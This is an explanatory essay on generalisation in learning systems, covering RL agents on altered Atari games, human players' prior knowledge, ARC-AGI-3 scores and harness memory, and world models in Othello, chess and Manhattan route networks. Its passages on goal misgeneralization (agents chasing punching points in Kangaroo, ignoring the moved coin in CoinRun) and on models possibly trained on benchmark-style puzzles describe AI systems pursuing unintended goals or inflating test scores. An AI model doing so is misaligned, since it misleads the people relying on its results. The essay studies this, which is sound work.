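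The test depends on which versions of a game are easier, but the same version can be easier for one learner and harder for another. For example, a stationary opponent makes Pong harder for an agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The researchers therefore checked their choices of easier versions with human players.

For the 2025 study, the researchers used HackAtari, a tool for altering Atari games. *HackAtari* (2024) had introduced the tool with 50 variations on 16 games. The researchers tested agents on 17 games, each with one to four altered versions. Some alterations removed dangers or obstacles, and others changed only colours or positions. The agents had trained only on the original games, typically for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed. Each agent then played 30 games of every version, and the researchers averaged the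 middle half of its scores.

During these tests, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. This rules out an agent that only replays a memorised sequence of moves.

### What happened to the scores

The table compares two of the agents with the human players on some of the altered games. Each entry gives the score on the original game, then the score on the altered one. IMPALA is an agent designed to train on many copies of a game at once.

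| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong | Opponent made lazy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo | Dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest | Enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved sideways | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
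| Ms. Pac-Man | Different level | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers measured each change relative to random play:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the player and of random play on the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the altered game. Random play in Pong loses by about 20.6 points in both versions. For the PPO agent, the formula gives (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, a loss of about 85% of its margin over random play.

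By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. It was the most robust of the five agents tested on all 15. Based on the published scores, the other four lost more than half their scores on 12 to 14 games. One of IMPALA's ten losses is doubtful, because its score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a loss only because the score for random play rose more, from 63 to 90.

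Some agents did much better on a simplified game. In the shooting game StarGunner, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stayed still, and DQN's roughly quadrupled, but PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,000. In Space Invaders, even moving the shields by one step lowered DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three steps lowered it to 475.

### The human players

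The researchers recruited people online and assigned each person one game. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played an altered version for another 15. They received a fixed payment and a bonus for high scores. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. The researchers started with 160 people and excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left 128, or about nine per game.

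People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, from 269 to 242, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. Those two alterations don't seem to have made the games easier for people, so the agents' losses on them are weaker evidence than their losses on the others.

The gains are hard to interpret precisely because everyone played the original version first. Some players would have improved in their second 15 minutes even if the game had stayed the same, and no group played the original twice for comparison. With so few players per game, many of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. The large gains are more convincing. People doubled their score in Freeway and scored about five times as much in Kangaroo, and in both games the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores on the two versions are far apart.

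People were not better players overall. In Pong with the lazy opponent, they lost by 12 points on average, only three fewer than the PPO agent, although the formula gives people a gain of 55% and the agent a loss of 85%. In Breakout with the red ball, IMPALA still scored more than seven times as much as people. The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports. The results show that people and agents respond differently to the same change, which reflects how they play rather than their level of skill.

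### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Delfosse and Blüml conclude that the agents often choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. An agent's "reason" here can be just the feature of the picture that controls its action. An agent that moves its paddle up because the opponent's paddle went up will usually hit the ball, even though the ball's position didn't cause the move.

This explanation fits Pong well but is harder to apply to Freeway, where a chicken has to cross several lanes of traffic. PPO scored 8 when all the cars stopped but 39 in another version that stopped them at the edge. IMPALA scored 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. An agent that had learned to wait for the car in front to pass might wait forever if that car never moves, depending on where the cars are. But this is a guess, and we can't tell from the scores alone what either agent was responding to.

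Kangaroo raises another problem. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her young and earns points for punching the monkeys that attack her. An agent could have learned to collect those points and ignore the rescue. It would then score nothing without the monkeys, even if it could climb well. The same may be true of Seaquest, where a submarine scores by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. C51, a variant of DQN, scored about 124,000 in the original Seaquest and zero without the enemies.

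*HackAtari* connects such failures with *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could still run and jump, but they lacked the intended goal. A score of zero in Kangaroo may be the same kind of failure, but we would have to watch the agent play to find out.

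### Frozen agents and experienced people

The comparison unfairly favors people because they could learn from every mistake during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Someone who took two minutes to work out the altered game would still show a gain over the full fifteen minutes. Comparing people's first attempts at the altered version with their last attempts at the original would remove much of this advantage.

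But the objection explains only why people did well. In Pong, an agent that could already track the ball would have had nothing to learn when the opponent stopped moving. The objection is stronger for Kangaroo, where an agent that scored by punching would need to find another way to score.

People also had a lifetime of experience, including knowledge of objects and games, and before playing they read a page about the game's objective, scoring and controls. A person who has read that the kangaroo must reach her young will still climb when the monkeys are gone. The agents had to infer the objective from the score, and in the original game punching earned points.

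These differences could explain why people developed the more general skill, which supports the distribution reading. But as with the English speaker who never learned Mandarin, they don't show that the agents had that skill too.

### Two rules with the same score

A stronger defence of the agents is that the ordinary games of Pong they trained on, like the pupil's exercises up to 1000, fit more than one rule. While the ball was approaching, an agent made nearly the same moves and earned nearly the same reward whether it went to the height of the ball or of the opponent's paddle. The two heights differed when the opponent missed, but by then the ball was leaving the far side of the screen and the agent had nothing to do.

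Other agents in the study received objects instead of raw pixels, which helps us judge this defence. Some saw a simplified picture in which plain shapes replaced the objects. Some received a separate picture for each kind of object, and others received only a list of the objects' kinds and positions. ScoBots, another design in the comparison, also works from a symbolic description of the objects. The agents in the table all learned by PPO.

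| What the agent receives | Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | Pong, lazy opponent | Freeway, all cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 391 → 4 | 18 → −15 | 31 → 8 |
| Plain shapes | 259 → 256 | 19 → 12 | 33 → 0 |
| A picture for each kind of object | 371 → 390 | 19 → 17 | 33 → 19 |
| A list of objects and positions | 38 → 38 | 19 → −20 | 31 → 0 |
| ScoBots | 21 → 21 | 16 → 17 | 30 → 41 |

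Agents trained on these inputs have no trouble with changed colours, because the inputs leave colour out. Their success shows that the original games contain enough information to learn a way of playing that doesn't depend on colour. It doesn't show that the pixel agent knew how to play with a red ball and merely failed to see it, because these are different agents, trained separately.

In Pong, the agent with the list did worst. It received the ball's height as a separate number, so it can't have failed because it was unable to pick the ball out of the picture. This result supports the defence based on training, because the ball's height and the paddle's height rise and fall together in ordinary games, and training on the score does little to make the agent rely on the ball's height rather than the paddle's.

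Yet the agent with a picture for each kind of object still won by 17 points, and ScoBots did as well as before. Both had learned from ordinary Pong, so if the training games alone caused the error, these agents should have made it too. The games made the shortcut possible, but whether an agent took it also depended on the agent's design. Similarly, the pupil's classmates did the same exercises but wrote 1002.

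This comparison is limited because at least two of the object-based designs trained for only 40 million frames, and several scores varied widely from game to game. No design was reliable everywhere. All the object-based agents scored zero in Seaquest without enemies, including the two that had coped best with the lazy opponent in Pong. We can still say that the agents that collapsed in Pong had not learned to return the ball independently of what the opponent did, although other agents learned to do so from the same game.

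### Rebuilding the games

The original Atari games are closed programs, and HackAtari can alter only what the console keeps in its memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes new versions of more than 45 games, written so that researchers can change almost anything. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders or take points away for punching.

The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on a wider range of alterations without further training. The agents mostly did worse on the altered games and rarely did better. They also found the same shortcuts as before in Kangaroo and Bank Heist, so the shortcuts probably did not depend on a quirk of the old software.

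Each agent learned a single game, so we can't tell from these results how an agent trained on many games would respond. That agent would have seen balls and opponents in many combinations, and it might lose points in some games by following the wrong object. A smaller experiment is also practical, since Delfosse and colleagues report that an agent can now train on 100 million steps of a game in under an hour. Researchers could include some games against a stationary opponent when they train an agent in Pong, then test it against an opponent that moves in the opposite direction to the ball. The agent would still return the ball if it had learned to follow it, but would go the wrong way if it had only learned to ignore a stationary paddle.

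## How people and machines learn an unfamiliar game

The Atari agents had trained on each game for weeks of play, while the people had practised for only minutes. Some researchers find this difference more revealing than any single mistake, because a program that needs thousands of times as much practice as a person perhaps never understands what the game is about. But the person's practice time doesn't include her earlier experience of climbing ladders, opening doors and playing other games.

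### Where a curve starts and how fast it rises

A *learning curve* plots how well a learner does against how much experience it has had. The starting point shows what the learner can do before any practice, and the slope shows how much it gains from each further minute or move.

Earlier learning can affect both how well someone starts and how fast they improve. Suppose a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker, equally good at languages, start Italian lessons together. The Spanish speaker will understand more on the first day and will probably improve faster for a while, because many Italian words resemble ones she knows. Faster improvement therefore doesn't prove that someone is better at learning.

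Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), recorded learning curves for 127 people, each playing one of four Atari games that was new to them. The players knew which keys to use but had to work out the rest. They beat random play within a minute. Within a few minutes they passed the score that DDQN, an improved version of the DQN agent, had reached after 115 hours.

The researchers accept that this comparison is unfair, because people start with a working visual system and DDQN has to learn one. They therefore also compared how fast people and DDQN improved from the same score. This comparison is fairer, but a person and a program with 500 points each may have learned very different things. The person may have worked out what most of the objects do, while the program may be repeating a pattern of moves that happens to earn 500 points. Researchers have to take away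 some of the person's knowledge to find out how much it contributes.

### A game with its clues hidden

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use prior knowledge in a new game by altering the game. The player guides a figure up ladders and along platforms to take a key to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Most of the altered versions changed only the picture, so the rules and the shortest route stayed the same. Each version had 120 players, who had not seen any other version and did not know the goal.

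| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need a different key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
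| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players of the original game had apparently recognised the two objects and guessed the goal from them.

Players depended less on knowing what particular objects were than on two general assumptions: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. They slowed down most when the game's graphics made these assumptions useless.

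Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent designed to explore when rewards are rare. It couldn't solve the full game, so they gave it a smaller one, which it solved in about 4 million actions. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference. But when similar things no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network is built to treat similar-looking patches of the screen alike. If so, one of the human players' assumptions was built into the agent.

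The researchers ran the agent mainly to check that the altered pictures weren't simply more complicated. Its results are some evidence that they weren't, but clutter that doesn't affect a network could still confuse people, and the averages include only runs in which the agent succeeded.

Hiding all the visual clues made people about eleven times slower. Much of their usual speed therefore depends on knowledge they already have. The true effect may be larger, because many people gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the pay, and because players still knew that things fall and what the arrow keys do. But decoys and disguises mislead people as well as depriving them of information, which could exaggerate the effect.

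Even so, these clues don't account for the whole gap between people and the agent. People made roughly 3,000 inputs a minute on the smaller game. At that rate, 20 minutes on the hardest version would be about 60,000 inputs, compared with the agent's 4 million on an easier game. People may have other useful knowledge, or they may learn more from each attempt, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

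Earlier learning can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Here people made an error that the agent did not, and their experience of other games explains it well.

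### Building a theory of the game

Some researchers put more emphasis on how people use their knowledge. They think a player forms a theory of how the game works, tests it and uses it to plan.

Tsividis and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. On their first attempt, people scored 356 points on average. Those who had watched a video of a good player scored 1,144, and those who had read the manual scored 1,848. Someone who watches a good player might just copy the moves, but a manual mostly describes the objects and the goal, so to benefit from it, readers have to use those facts to work out their own moves.

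In a third condition, the researchers blurred the birds, fish and other animals so that players couldn't tell what they were. The average score was 417, not significantly different from that in the normal game. This seems to conflict with Dubey and colleagues' results, but the ice, water and igloo were still recognisable. Recognising a bird also helps little in a game where birds push people. Individual scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

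A player with a theory of the game should be able to use it for goals other than winning. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, with little or no further practice. An agent that had learned only which moves earn points would have to start learning again.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that learns by forming theories. EMPA assumes that objects of the same kind follow the same rules and that most events happen when objects touch. If it has never seen a certain kind of object touched, it plans a route to touch one and observes the result. It then chooses the rules that best explain everything it has seen, and uses them to simulate possible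 moves and find a way to win.

The researchers compared EMPA with DDQN and 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours differed between players, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape or colour. People still usually finished within 1,000 moves. But objects were still distinct, and those of the same kind shared a colour, so players could use the two assumptions that mattered most in the redrawn platform game.

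The researchers measured learning by

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / moves taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 moves, an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN needed 250,000 moves to win two levels and had won no others after a million moves. Even counting only the first 250,000, its efficiency is 2/5 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, less than 1/1,500 of EMPA's.

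EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA failed on many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with largely random moves.

But EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to detect them. It also expressed its theories in part of the language the games were written in, so it searched for the right kind of rules from the start. There are still more than 10³⁷ possible games with ten kinds of object, but Tsividis and colleagues accept that EMPA might do worse in a world that doesn't fit its assumptions. Their results show that a learner with suitable assumptions can learn these games quickly by testing theories. It is less certain that people learn in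 the same way, though like EMPA they headed for unfamiliar objects and touched deadly ones only a few times. DDQN typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

People probably need their earlier learning to form any theories about a new game. A player who dies after touching a red block can conclude that red blocks are deadly only if she assumes that they behave alike. When Dubey and colleagues hid every visual clue, players moved around almost at random.

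### New games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests for AI systems, designed to be unfamiliar to everyone. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player moves by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. The games are turn-based, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers relied on basic ideas such as objects colliding or falling, but avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

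The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. To check this, it had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level, so up to eight of the ten could have failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, whereas Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that humans reliably score over 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is compatible with the foundation's rule for including games.

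A program's score on each level depends on how many moves it makes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the program's number of moves, and h is roughly the median for the people who finished the level. A program that takes twice h moves scores 25%, and one that takes ten times h scores 1%. A program that takes fewer than h moves earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1.

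Suppose a program plays a game with five levels. It matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many moves on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25 / 15 = 15%

If it had matched the human figure on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%.

To save money, the foundation stops a program once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A program that would have succeeded with six times the human number therefore scores zero on that level, just like one that would never have succeeded. Thinking between moves does not affect the score, so the score measures how much experience of the game a program needs.

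When the games came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* puts Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Alberto gives the next three scores in the table, and the last two come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

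| Model | Score in the standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Some of this rise could come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and may have trained it on puzzles of this type, though nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

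### What the model could remember

A language model needs other software to play a game. This software, called a *harness*, shows the model the board, sends its moves to the game and determines what information from earlier moves it can use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward any notes the model writes. ARC Prize also tested it with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's methods of managing memory. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

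| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the level is the same, the harnesses' scores differ by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. The model could still see a record of recent moves and its short notes, but it had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

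There is a good case for treating the lost memory as an auxiliary factor, since human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter doesn't change what the model learned in training, and it contains no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every user, but rejects harnesses made for these games. Such harnesses can contain their builders' understanding of the games. Duke University researchers who had seen some of the games put some of their own understanding into a harness. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another.

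On the other hand, the adapter may provide a better memory than people have. The human testers had no scratch pad, so even the notes in the Standard harness are help they didn't get. With no reasoning effort (the bottom row of the table), the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. That gain probably came from a fuller record of the game, and people can't recall dozens of earlier boards exactly.

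Researchers could test both possibilities with people. They could have a different person make each move, using only the previous players' notes. If scores fell sharply, the Standard harness would be a poor test of how well anyone learns a game. They could also let players review a recording of their own game. If players then needed far fewer moves, the adapter would be giving Astra an advantage over the original testers.

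Astra learned nearly all of the remaining games with the adapter, so the 62.7% doesn't show that it was unable to learn them. At maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels. But limited memory doesn't explain every low score, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester with similar help.

The format of the games may be another auxiliary factor. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3's private games, but it cleared every level of the text versions, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of moves. However, some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial, so the text versions couldn't reproduce them exactly and may have left out part of the task as well as the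 grid format.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the grid format isn't what holds models back, since Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. That result shows a model can play from the grid when it has a suitable strategy. The format could still make a difference to a model that has to find a strategy, because it may not yet know which parts of the grid matter.

### What a slow curve proves

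On the absence reading, a slow learner lacks the understanding of objects, causes and goals that lets a person learn from a single collision. DDQN's hundreds of encounters with deadly objects fit this reading well. But they only show what DDQN lacked while it was learning. It may have acquired some of that understanding by the end, and a slow learner may end up as capable as a fast one.

To find out what a slow learner eventually learned, we have to change the task, as researchers did with the altered Atari games. In the 2021 experiments, DDQN won the first four levels of a game called Butterflies in as few as 20,000 moves, which is fast for DDQN. It then failed to win the fifth in a million moves because the obstacles had a slightly different layout. This failure is better evidence that DDQN lacked a general grasp of the game than its slowness in Bait, because it shows how little of what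 DDQN learned on the earlier levels carried over to the next one.

On the distribution reading, a slow learning curve shows only that the learner started with less relevant experience. This predicts that people will slow down when they can't use their earlier learning, as they did in the redrawn platform game. It also predicts that a program with enough relevant experience will learn new games quickly. Astra fits, but it differs from DDQN in design as well as training, and we don't know how many similar games it had practised.

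A defender of the distribution reading can accept that DDQN lacked something and still claim that more varied experience would fix the problem without changing the agent's design. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an agent on hundreds of different games, leave another copy untrained, and give both a game unlike any of those. If the trained copy started with a higher score but improved no faster than the untrained copy did from that same score, its experience would have given it only a head start. If it also improved faster, it would have learned something about how to learn games. If it did no better than the untrained copy, the absence reading would become more plausible for agents of that design.

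## Othello and street-map models trained on different data

We can test whether different training would prevent an error by comparing networks of the same type that learned from different examples. Researchers have done this with the board game Othello and with taxi routes through Manhattan. In both cases, a network trained on random moves handled unexpected situations that caused a network trained on skilled play or efficient routes to fail.

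### Othello without a board

Othello's board has 64 squares, with two black and two white discs in the centre at the start. Players take turns adding a disc of their own colour, which must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal now.

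Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was written as a square, such as F4 or D6, and the network learned to predict the next one. It never saw a board or the rules. At first the squares were just 60 symbols to it, with nothing to indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

The researchers trained one copy of the Othello model on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games held out of training, the championship copy's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-game copy's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They trained a third copy on random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games outside its training data, so it can't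 have been relying on memorized games.

### Finding the board inside the network

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares for the copy trained on random games, 9.4% for the copy trained on championship games, and about 25% for an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour there, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network relied on this record of the board, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 test positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors (legal moves missed or illegal moves included) when compared with the legal moves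 on the edited board, against 2.68 without the edit to the activations. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of KataGo's activations on closed and broken rings, because the researchers changed the activations and the predicted moves changed to match.

In earlier work, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, failed on over 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network had recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

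Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network doesn't always compute the board first. Most squares are full by then and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

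Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite a 2024 post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" as showing that the network's model of the game is fragmented. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when Othello models extrapolate from a little new information, they tend to rely on which moves are legal next rather than on the full board. By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. The networks seem to represent the board, but they don't always rely on it.

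### Two tests for a map

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of anything. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where a player may use any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. So they propose two tests that cover more than the next move.

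A map of four streets around a square block shows how the tests work. All the streets are two-way except the northern one, which runs only east.

| Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| North-west | East, south |
| North-east | South |
| South-east | North, west |
| South-west | North, east |

The *compression* test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place. Starting from the north-west corner, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to the south-east corner. Suppose a model correctly allows north or west after either route but allows "north, west" only after the first. It passes a check of the next turn but fails the compression test, because it treats one corner as two.

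A model that allowed every turn everywhere would pass this test, since it would treat all routes alike. The *distinction* test therefore asks whether routes that lead to different places get different continuations. From the north-west corner, "south" leads to the south-west corner and "east" to the north-east one. North and east are legal at the first of these corners but not at the second. Suppose the model allows north and west after "south", but only south after "east". It has found two differences, one of them real, and missed another real one:

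precision = real differences found / all differences found = 1/2

recall = real differences found / all real differences = 1/2

A network gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if each of its moves had a probability above 1%. In their compression test, they tried 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch meant failure.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

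Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed the start, the destination and every turn. One model learned from the shortest routes. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, computed after altering the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and on new trips the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

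The researchers also tested the two copies of Othello-GPT. A perfect model would score 1 in every column.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

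They then forced detours. Each move had some chance of being replaced with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The next table gives the percentage of routes or games that were still valid at the end.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Championship Othello | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
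| Random Othello | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the chance of completing 38 turns without one is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. The model completed 69% of its routes, so one detour seems to have been enough to make most of the affected trips fail. Even the random-walk model completed only 74% of its trips when the chance of a detour was 75%, and only 51% when each detour was the legal turn it rated lowest.

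The two tests are somewhat unfair to models trained on skilled behaviour. A model trained on champions' games will give a legal but terrible move a very low probability, and the tests count that move as forbidden. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect knowledge of good play. But this doesn't explain the detour results, because the championship model made illegal moves after detours.

Another problem is that the training sets differed in size. Othello-GPT's random games outnumbered the championship games by more than 170 to 1. The random-walk model learned from 91 million routes, while the shortest-route model learned from 2.9 million and was a much smaller network. The model trained on noisy shortest routes is a better comparison, since its network was the same size as the random-walk model's and it had 31 million routes. It still did badly, but this comparison doesn't completely separate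 the effects of variety and quantity.

### Chess models with equal numbers of games

Balogh and Jelasity's experiments with chess help to separate the effects of different training from a lack of understanding. They trained 24 networks with the same design to predict moves, some on random games and some on games played by people or strong programs. Each network then played against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply.

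With 500,000 training games and ordinary next-move training, random games gave no clear advantage. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, and the one trained on high-quality games did so in 82%. More training games helped both kinds of network. The network that looked most reliable was trained on 16 million human games and made an illegal move in only 11% of games against the random opponent.

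Much of that reliability depended on familiar positions. When the researchers began each game with 60 random moves, the random opponent succeeded in 50% of games. The success rate of a stronger opponent, which looked for the move most likely to provoke an error, rose from under 40% to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network's own good moves normally keep the game close to positions it has seen. A large collection of skilled games can therefore hide gaps in what a model has learned. But random games aren't always better, and some of the difference between the two Othello models may be due to the number of games.

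They also report that in most of their networks, the board that a probe read had no causal role in the predictions. When one of the networks trained on the most games made an illegal move, the probe's board usually showed that the move was illegal. But the probe read only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished choosing its move. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in the middle layers, so the chess networks could have used the board in earlier layers.

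### A model that loses its place

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering Manhattan's street map. When they reconstructed a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others had to pass over other streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map.

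| What they could recover from the activations | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersection reached after a given turn | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

To check that the random-walk model used this map, the researchers edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, where reaching the destination required a different turn. Across 200 cases, the edit raised the rate at which the model chose the correct turn for the new position from 0% to 93%.

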